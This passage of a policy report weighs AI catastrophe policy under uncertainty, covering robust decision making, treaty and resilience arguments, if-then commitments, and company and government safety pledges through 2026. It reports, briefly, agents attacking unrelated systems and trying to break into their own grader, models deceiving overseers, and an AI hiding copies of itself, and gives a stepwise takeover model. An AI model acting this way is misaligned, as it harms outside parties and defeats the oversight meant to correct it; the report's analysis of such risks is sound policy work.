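All the rules so far are for choosing from a fixed list of options. *Robust decision making*, a method that RAND developed for problems of deep uncertainty, also helps people improve the list. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), analysts use it to plan water supplies, energy systems and coastal defences. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it as "running the analysis backward". Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail, instead of forecasting the future and choosing a plan to suit it.

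Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes how the method stress-tests strategies over many plausible paths into the future. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The people involved list the policies they are considering, the outcomes they care about and the facts they dispute.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each policy would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
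3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies to remove those weaknesses, and test them again.

A small version with the example measures shows what this adds. Suppose people disagree about the default risk, which could be any of six values from 1% to 90%, and about whether the drastic measure would ruin 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the safe cases. This gives 30 possible futures. A measure fails in a future if it leaves the risk more than five percentage points above the lowest risk any available measure achieves there. The table counts each measure's failures among the five futures for each default risk.

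| Default risk | Inaction fails | Moderate measure fails | Drastic measure fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The moderate and drastic measures each fail in 11 of the 30 futures, but for different reasons. The moderate measure fails only when the default risk is 40% or more. The drastic one fails only when it ruins at least 10% of the safe cases and the default risk is below 60%. It doesn't fail in any of the six futures where it ruins just 5% of the safe cases, so its supporters could use the analysis to look for a version that ruins no more than that, perhaps by limiting the use of force. They would gain more from this than from another argument about p(doom).

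The totals are not probabilities. An analyst who called the two measures equally good because each failed 11 times would be giving all 30 futures equal weight, and could change the totals by adding more futures with a high default risk. The limit of five percentage points is also a choice. The method works well for showing people with different estimates which of their disagreements affect the decision.

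### The method applied to climate and to AI

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The researchers built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published parts, which differed in how the economy and population grow, how the climate responds to emissions, what cutting emissions costs and how much damage warming does. They calculated the best path for cutting emissions in each version, then tested every path in all 100 versions and compared the regrets.

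The path that minimised the largest regret reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave all the versions equal weight and maximised average welfare, the best path reached net zero nearly 30 years later. Peak warming under the first path ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on the version. Across all the paths, peak warming reached as much as 5°C.

The reason is that emitting too much carbon did much more harm than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes caused four times as much regret on average as an equal shortfall, and about 15 times as much in the worst case. The largest regrets came from versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

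The 30-year gap may overstate the effect of caution. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the smallest *average* regret, and that path reached zero in 2050 too. The best possible result in each version does not depend on the path a government follows, so minimising average regret should lead to the same path as maximising average welfare if the units, weights and candidates are the same. But the equal-weight path was not one of the 100 candidates. Part of the gap could therefore come from the list of candidates or from how the study measured regret.

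The study also assumes that governments choose one path and never adjust it as they learn. It includes much less variety in the costs of cutting emissions than in the damage from warming, because few suitable cost models exist. An AI study could easily have the same imbalance. If analysts modelled 20 ways for AI to cause a disaster and only one way for a ban to do so, the largest regrets would probably come from doing too little. The climate result is therefore no evidence that the same rule would favour drastic action on AI, where doing too little and doing too much could both be catastrophic.

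Researchers have applied robust decision making to AI policy, though not to catastrophe. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. Sytsma distinguishes *horizontal* automation, where machines take over people's tasks, from *vertical* automation, which improves processes machines already carry out. All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the goal was growth or lower inequality. Sytsma suggests also moderately restraining horizontal automation if the goal is to limit inequality while at least maintaining past growth.

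These packages are robust only for the outcomes in the model, income and inequality. Subsidies that make automated systems improve faster might also make a loss of control more likely, and the simulation could not show this. Mengesha recommends robust decision making for the safety policies of leading AI developers but does not apply it. Nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind comparing measures such as testing, a pause and a treaty by their effect on catastrophic risk. The main obstacle is that researchers have no tested model of how such a catastrophe would happen, so the results would depend on invented figures, like those in the tables in this report.

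### Whether to sign a treaty

Governments can set out what would follow if they were wrong, even without a simulation. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) developed a way to check whether decision-makers understand a decision well enough to make it. They tried it on Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty against superintelligence.

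They list the consequences of each error. If countries refuse to sign and the warning is right, humanity goes extinct. If a country halts development and the warning is wrong, it may fall behind countries that do not sign or that break the treaty, and lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits. A cure for cancer, for example, might come many years late.

On this list, maximin favours signing however unlikely extinction is, because losing benefits is less bad than losing everyone. Minimax regret favours signing too. But the list leaves out catastrophes that the treaty itself could cause, through a war over enforcement or a secret project with few safeguards. If these are included, either choice could end in disaster, and a government would have to judge which disaster was more likely.

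Barrett and colleagues also consider whether each choice is reversible. A country that signs could later withdraw and resume development, and one that refuses could sign later, but these options are not equally reliable. According to the argument for the treaty, the first fatal failure would be final, and a dangerous AI would hide its intentions until it had control. If so, a country waiting for a warning might never get the chance to sign. But withdrawal may also be difficult if the treaty has dispersed research teams or dismantled the chip industry.

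In Barrett and colleagues' analysis, the prediction of disaster rests on four claims: that current techniques can produce superintelligence, that it would not share human goals, that it could overpower people, and that there would be no second chance. The decision to sign a treaty depends on two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the disaster and that countries must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues find that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these two much less fully. A head of government could accept the prediction and still reasonably ask for more evidence about the treaty.

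The way people frame the decision also leaves out catastrophes involving weaker AI, such as a terrorist attack, and steps that one country could take alone. It assumes that developers will keep using current training methods, although other methods might produce safer systems. No decision rule can make up for these gaps, because a rule compares only the options and outcomes included in the decision table.

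Barrett and colleagues note that regulators often license machines that nobody has built yet, because they can rely on similar machines and well-tested theories. Neither exists for superintelligence, so people can judge only the quality of the reasoning. Barrett and colleagues advise making decisions in ways that increase understanding, for example by introducing systems gradually. Supporters of the treaty would answer that gradual steps are safe only if people can tell which step will be fatal.

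### The case for keeping expected value

Many economists would still weight each outcome by a probability, even a rough one. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that people act as though they had assigned a probability to every event.

Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this does not mean the dogs know the odds. He also borrows Elster's example of a political scientist who could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would think of acting on it.

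This is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but it does not show that another rule would do better. Nobody has to make a decision today that depends on Norway's government in the year 3000, whereas governments are already choosing an AI policy, even if the choice is inaction. The other rules also rely on a judgement about which possibilities are realistic, and beyond that they ignore evidence about how likely each one is. If new research made the 90% estimate ten times less plausible without ruling it out, maximin and minimax regret would still recommend the drastic measure. Expected value would give the estimate much less weight and might recommend something else.

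Ignoring probabilities would also make it harder to divide money among many dangers. Sunstein points out that a society following maximin might spend everything on a few possible catastrophes and have nothing left for lesser disasters with a 90% chance of happening.

Expected value can often guide a choice without precise estimates. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall.

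The choice is hard when the best option changes within the range of estimates, as it does in the first table. If a minister gives the 90% estimate some chance of being right and divides the remaining probability equally between the 1% and 20% estimates, the drastic measure has the lowest expected risk only when that chance is more than about 40%. The minister could still choose the weight to justify a decision already made, but opponents could challenge it once it was public.

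## Which measures make sense under most estimates?

The moderate measure in the earlier examples would raise a default risk of 1%, and the drastic one would raise a default risk of 20%. A *robust* measure does acceptably well in both cases, and at 90% too, even if it is not the best choice under any single estimate. Such a measure has four features:

- It costs little, or brings other benefits, if the risk is small.
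- It lowers the risk noticeably if the risk is large.
- It seldom backfires.
- It gives people more information or more options later.

A nearly harmless measure can still fail this test. If the example research programme saved 0.5% of the doomed cases instead of 5%, its break-even probability would rise from 0.2% to about 2%, which is above many sceptics' estimates.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came to favour robust measures after reviewing OpenAI's decision in 2019, when he worked there, to delay releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that the predicted misuses did happen, but mostly years later, with much better systems and less effect than he had expected. He suspects that holding GPT-2 back encouraged others to copy it. He also estimates that the cost of training such a model fell from about $50,000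 to $250 in five years, so no restriction could have lasted long. He concluded that it is better to promote a few ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" than to bet on policies designed for one future. His main example is government monitoring of what AI can do and how it affects society.

People can disagree about which measures are low-regret. In *Import AI 405* (2025), Clark's "no regret" actions include investment in chip factories and electricity generation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, include extending America's AI lead over China. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely by default might regret these measures, because they could speed up the AI development that person wants to stop.

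### Resilience and single points of failure

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and expect people to stay in control of it. They present this as the median outcome, and propose a broader programme of policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if they were wrong.

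They doubt that governments can compromise between this view and the fear of superintelligence, because some measures that help under one would do harm under the other. Licences for powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but would leave fewer companies controlling AI. Open models spread defensive tools widely, but could also put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control.

Their programme starts with reducing uncertainty. Governments would pay for research on how criminals actually use AI, monitor AI failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help them make decisions. Governments would also count the information a policy produces as one of its benefits.

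The programme then relies on *resilience*, the capacity of a system to absorb harm and keep working. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the example of computer worms. People defended themselves with better browsers, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to the internet. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders benefited because they had deeper access to the systems being tested.

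Biological attacks also depend on steps that defenders can obstruct, such as ordering genetic material. Clark describes a 2023 experiment in which MIT researchers placed 25 disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus and the gene for the poison ricin, and 24 succeeded. Better screening of orders would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid concentrating AI in a few hands. If thousands of services rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. Confining powerful AI to a few companies would also leave society poorly prepared if someone stole a model. They therefore favour competition, open models and several regulators. But they admit that these steps could make a superintelligence harder to control, so by their own account this part of the programme is not robust.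 They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed the programme further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but still think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and treat alignment as only one defence among many. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly whether it can. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced.

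Building resilience is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Meanwhile, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. A government that promises resilience but never funds it has in practice chosen inaction.

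### When AI outmatches its defenders

Past defences worked against people, or programs people had written. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI may differ greatly from earlier technologies, and that progress on alignment and governance is urgent. If an AI system could find flaws faster than anyone could repair them, wider use of weaker tools might not protect its targets. Defenders might also depend on copies of the same system. Resilience would not help after extinction, because recovery requires survivors.

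Suppose an AI system needs to succeed at four steps to take over, such as copying itself, getting money, gaining access to weapons and avoiding detection. If it has an 80% chance at each step, it takes over about 41% of the time. Defences that cut each chance to 60% would reduce this to 13%. But if the system is so capable that the same defences only cut each chance from 99% to 97%, its overall chance falls from 96% to 89%.

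Resilience is therefore most useful against human attackers and moderately capable AI. It could still matter to someone who expects superintelligence, if weaker systems come first and could do enough damage to make later ones harder to control. But that person also needs measures that stop companies from building a system no one can resist.

### Five measures at low and high risk

People who think catastrophe is unlikely can still support some safety policies. They may want protection from ordinary crime and accidents, or insurance against being wrong. Fist and colleagues add that if governments don't prepare and AI causes serious disruption, a political backlash could produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Governments also don't need an exact probability to act early. A critic of Narayanan and Kapoor notes in Lawfare that regulators in other fields have often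 had to work without one.

| Measure | If the risk is low | If the risk is high | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps developers fix ordinary faults | Gives warning of a loss of control | Staff time and exposure of sensitive details |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes lawbreaking and poor security | Reveals dangers that a company hides | Mistaken alarms and leaked secrets |
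| Outside testing | Finds faults before customers do | May stop a dangerous release | Delay, fees and misplaced trust |
| Security of model weights | Protects companies from theft | Keeps dangerous models from hostile or careless groups | Slower and less pleasant research |
| Crisis preparedness | Helps with cyberattacks and epidemics | May contain an AI system that escapes | Permanent staff, drills and equipment |

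**Incident reporting** would fill a gap in the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news stories, so it misses incidents that journalists never hear about. Two bills before the US Congress would also cover models that companies use only internally, according to Fist and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research.

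The best evidence for incident reporting comes from other fields. Mengesha notes that international health rules require countries to raise an alarm within a set time, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. Both let people in different countries respond to the same facts. Reports about AI would be less useful if no agency had the skill or authority to act on them, or if a crisis developed in hours.

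**Whistleblower protection** helps when a company breaks a reporting rule or does not recognise a danger. Much of the best information about automated AI research never leaves the companies, so their employees may be the only people who can raise an alarm. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report lawbreaking, security flaws or dangers to the public. It would cost the government little, but its effect on catastrophic risk is unknown.

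Disclosure can backfire if an employee publishes details that help someone misuse a model. When hundreds of employees could do so, one person's bad judgement would be enough, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce this danger, provided the regulator investigates them.

Only some forms of **outside testing** make sense under most estimates. Clark thinks building up independent testers is useful however soon powerful AI arrives. But he lists compulsory testing before release among the actions people may regret if powerful AI is still far away, because it would be costly and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's Senate Bill 1047.

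Fist and colleagues propose giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. With that money, a health programme that saved one life for every $5,000 could save 16,800 people. To match it in expectation, counting only people alive now, the centre would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 480,000. That is about 1/1,800 of a default risk of 0.38%, or 1/48 of a default risk of 0.01%. A sceptic with the lower estimate could reasonably ask for evidence that testing reduces the risk that much, unless its other benefits justified the budget.

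Such evidence is thin. Mengesha cites research by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who found that even sophisticated evaluations fail to capture how risks develop in the real world. A poor test can also give *false assurance*, which leads people to drop other precautions. Suppose ten in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches five of them. If certification leads customers to more than double the access they give models, and the harm from the remaining dangerous ones rises in proportion, the test increases total harm. If the test catches only two, any increase in access above 25% has the same effect. Testers can reduce this danger by publishing what they did not test and refusing to call a model safe.

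**Securing model weights** means protecting the numbers a model learns in training from theft, since anyone who steals them can run the model. It matters most if a company's unreleased model can do something public models cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the gap between leading and publicly available models is at most a few months. If so, good security might delay a criminal by only that long. A few months would still be valuable if defenders used them to repair software or if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

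Moderate security pays for itself partly by protecting trade secrets. But Clark warns that extreme security would make work at the laboratories miserable and slow progress, and that companies might abandon the measures if the danger failed to appear. The case for stronger security is based on reasoning about what thieves could do, not on a measured reduction in catastrophic risk.

### Planning for a crisis

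Companies' safety policies mostly describe how each will prevent its own models from doing harm. Mengesha argues that they neglect what companies and governments should do together if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers but be unable to improve itself further. The developer, the cloud provider and the government would then have to agree on how dangerous it was and who should shut it down, perhaps without having discussed either question before.

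Each company has little reason to prepare for this alone, because it would pay for a benefit that everyone would share. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In climate experiments that Mengesha describes, people had to pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

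Mengesha proposes a public registry of crisis plans. Officials would publish a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file how they would respond to each, what would trigger the response and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff could spot incompatible plans or tasks that each participant had left to others. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. Plans could remain confidential, but companies may still resist writing them because vague promises leave them more freedom.

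Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply robust decision making to government planning. They start with what a government might need to do, such as contain a model already in use, rather than with the most likely disaster. They then rate these capabilities across varied scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack or cyberattack. In most cases, they judge that a government could use the capability in time only if it had prepared beforehand.

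They also compared decision rules, including one that favours measures with no regrets and one that considers only the worst cases. Mobilising a government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of these rules, so a government could start on both before settling its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing models in use.

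These results are tentative, because the team covered only 13 of its 65 capabilities and supplied the ratings itself, with no more than two for each. But they suggest why a loss of control would be hard to manage. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any. If each capability worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. Biological attacks required fewer capabilities, some of which existing institutions could supply.

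Preparation can also give false assurance. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. A government that rehearsed only for a cyberattack might be unready for an AI system that hid copies of itself. Varied drills reduce this danger, but they cannot replace prevention, which Mengesha still considers the best investment against existential risk.

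### Too weak if catastrophe is likely

In March 2025, Clark said his "no regret" actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Suppose each of the five measures prevents 5% of the catastrophes that remain after the others. Together they would prevent about 23%, which lowers a default risk of 90% only to about 70%. Someone who puts the default risk at 90% would be right to say that a government that took only these measures had failed.

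This is a reason to add stronger measures while keeping the modest ones, unless the modest ones make people complacent. Suppose a treaty would cut the 90% risk to 30% and has a 40% chance of passing. Without the five measures, the overall risk is 66%. Even if the five measures don't reduce the risk further once a treaty exists, adopting them raises the overall risk only if complacency cuts the treaty's chance of passing from 40% to below about 10%.

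Some cheap measures also make stronger ones possible. Fist and colleagues recommend funding technology that would let rival countries check how each other's AI chips are used without revealing their secrets. They estimate that barely 50 people in the world work on it. A sceptic might support this research because it could prevent a cruder, more intrusive treaty, and someone who expects disaster might support it because a treaty could depend on it.

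### Too strong if the danger is small

Clark objects from the other side that "Policy is a ratchet". He thinks governments seldom give up powers, so even a modest rule sets a minimum for later control. He cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appears to have discouraged building reactors. An agency that starts by collecting incident reports could later demand approval for every new model.

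Historical examples only partly support this fear. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But government surveillance expanded partly because of terrorism with dynamite.

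Modest rules can also entrench large companies. If reporting and testing cost $5 million a year, they would take up 0.05% of a large company's $10 billion revenue but 25% of a start-up's $20 million revenue. Exempting small companies would protect competition, but the rules might then miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model. A government could instead pay for the tests, which would move the cost to taxpayers.

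Governments may also set rules before anyone knows what to require. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them, so early laws might have produced paperwork of little value. A law can limit an agency's power by listing exactly which incidents companies must report, but the list may leave out a danger legislators did not foresee.

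## Can policy tighten or loosen as evidence arrives?

A rule that suits today's AI systems may be too weak for next year's, or may guard against a danger that never comes. Governments and companies can prepare for both possibilities by deciding in advance what evidence would make them tighten or loosen it. One example is an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated sign of danger appears.

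### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it through one example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The danger is that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The sign of danger, or "tripwire", is a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise.

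If a model reaches the tripwire, its developer may release it only in a form that would reliably refuse to give such advice, even to a determined user. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model, which in practice means pausing development as the tripwire gets close.

The most direct test would be to let novices try to build a weapon with the model's help, but that would be far too dangerous. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play the part of the AI, to learn where advice helps most. These experiments are slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology instead. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a useful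 adviser, but a good score does not prove that a model would be useful.

Even a good experiment needs many participants. If 20 novices try the harmless version and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the result does not rule out a rate of 10%. Ruling that out would take 29 failures and no successes.

Safeguards also take time to build, so a commitment needs a buffer. Suppose the safeguards take six months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, the rate cited by the United Nations panel, it would grow 1.8- to 2.8-fold in that time. To be ready even at the faster rate, the developer should start when models can handle tasks about a third as long as the dangerous ones.

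Karnofsky expected companies to enforce the first commitments themselves, with some scrutiny from their boards and outside auditors. Regulators could take over once the methods had matured, which he thought might take as little as two years. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### What a good warning is worth

People can support an if-then commitment without agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone who expects the tripwire to be crossed soon will expect strong precautions soon, while a sceptic will expect the commitment to require little more than the tests.

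A trigger can also make a dangerous measure safer to adopt. The drastic measure in the earlier examples saves 60% of the doomed cases and ruins 30% of the safe ones. Suppose a government waits to use it until a warning sign appears. If the sign appears in time in 80% of the doomed cases and as a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones, the policy saves 48% of the doomed cases and ruins 3% of the safe ones. Its break-even probability is 0.03/0.51, or about 6%, compared with 33% for using the measure at once.

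The table compares the risk that remains under this policy with the risk if the sign appears in time in only 30% of the doomed cases.

| Default risk | Moderate measure now | Drastic measure now | Drastic measure after a good warning sign (80%) | Drastic measure after a poor warning sign (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 30.1% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 31% | 7.9% | 10.9% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 34% | 22.6% | 34.6% |
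| 90% | 72.1% | 39% | 47.1% | 74.1% |

Waiting for the good sign is the best of these policies when the default risk is between about 7% and 69%. Above 69%, too many catastrophes arrive without warning, and the government should act at once. The moderate measure leaves a risk two percentage points lower than waiting for the poor sign does, whatever the default risk. The figures also depend on the drastic measure working as well late as early, but a ban may work less well late if dangerous systems have already spread.

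### How companies changed their promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, rated dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. As Karnofsky describes it, OpenAI could release a model only if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium, and could keep developing a model only if they brought the rating down to high.

Under the framework as OpenAI revised it in April 2025, a model reaches the "high" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. An internal group reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. In July 2025, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its new ChatGPT agent had reached this level, but it rightly left a buffer by treating the agent as though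 it had and adding safeguards.

The same revision gave OpenAI more freedom elsewhere. It removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment. Karnofsky had recommended similar escape clauses so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. The weakness of such clauses is that one company's lapse can release all the others from their promises.

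Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. That may be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. Outsiders who had relied on the promise learned that a company can withdraw a commitment before having to sacrifice anything to keep it.

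*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims, and models have since done such things or come close. There can be good reasons to move a threshold, since few people in 2020 could have known that deceptive behaviour would first appear in models too weak to do much harm with it. But a company making the comparison would at least have to explain what it had learned since then.

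### From limited rules to pacing

Dario Amodei's policy proposals became stricter during 2026 as the evidence changed. In January, he asked for limited rules while people found out whether the evidence supported stronger ones. By June, he thought it did, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that leading systems posed serious cybersecurity risks. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating advanced models like aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and government power to block unsafe ones. He wanted to keep tougher measures for a time when AI looked more like nuclear material than aircraft.

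In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation. This process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that in 6–12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would not be a catastrophe in the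 sense used here, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing.

Amodei wants pacing, not a halt, with outsiders checking that companies use the extra time to make their models safe. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
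3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei compares slowing down in 2023, when models were much weaker, to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He believes an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

His rivals quickly agreed in principle. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both said development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman promised OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, also names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who agreed.

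In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a pause but set out five principles for a US law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every such model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
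- All leading companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei changed his mind faster than Congress could pass a law. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had predicted this problem with his earlier plan of transparency first and binding rules later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and California did not pass Senate Bill 53, a fairly mild transparency law, until September 2025. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows between 29- and 360-fold over those 34 months. Legislators could shorten the delay by passing the stronger rules early, to take effect only if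 a stated threshold is crossed.

### What the promises require

Federal policy had already loosened and then tightened. President Trump ended the Biden administration's safety review of powerful models in January 2025 and brought back a version of it in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. After the industry objected, the signed order allowed 30.

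On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all three.

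The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for later laws. Its four layers could reveal a problem, but they include no threshold of danger at which a company should stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility.

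OpenAI's decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to an if-then commitment in action. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. But OpenAI set the standards, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and no outside rule obliged it to act. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

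International promises were weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year. The request is not binding, but it sets a date by which others can judge governments.

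Anthropic has signed declarations, and Amodei says it has also begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Stanton, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on improving future models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

No public evidence suggests that AI progress as a whole had slowed by early December. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November, partly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Progress might have been faster without these steps, but they were too recent and too small for anyone to measure the difference.

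Lifland has projected how much such steps could delay AI progress. If companies waited 60–90 days before using each improved model for AI research, as Amodei suggests, full automation of that research would come about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would come 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer. These estimates come from an uncertain model, and those for the 60–90 day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

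### Who gains, and who would follow?

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Trent writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting companies already ahead. This objection is stronger against some of the five principles than others. Risk assessments and testing cost small companies a larger share of their revenue, and a limit on the whole industry's pace could keep the current leaders ahead. But a waiting period for models much stronger than existing ones would restrict the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic also bears the commercial cost of its own delay.

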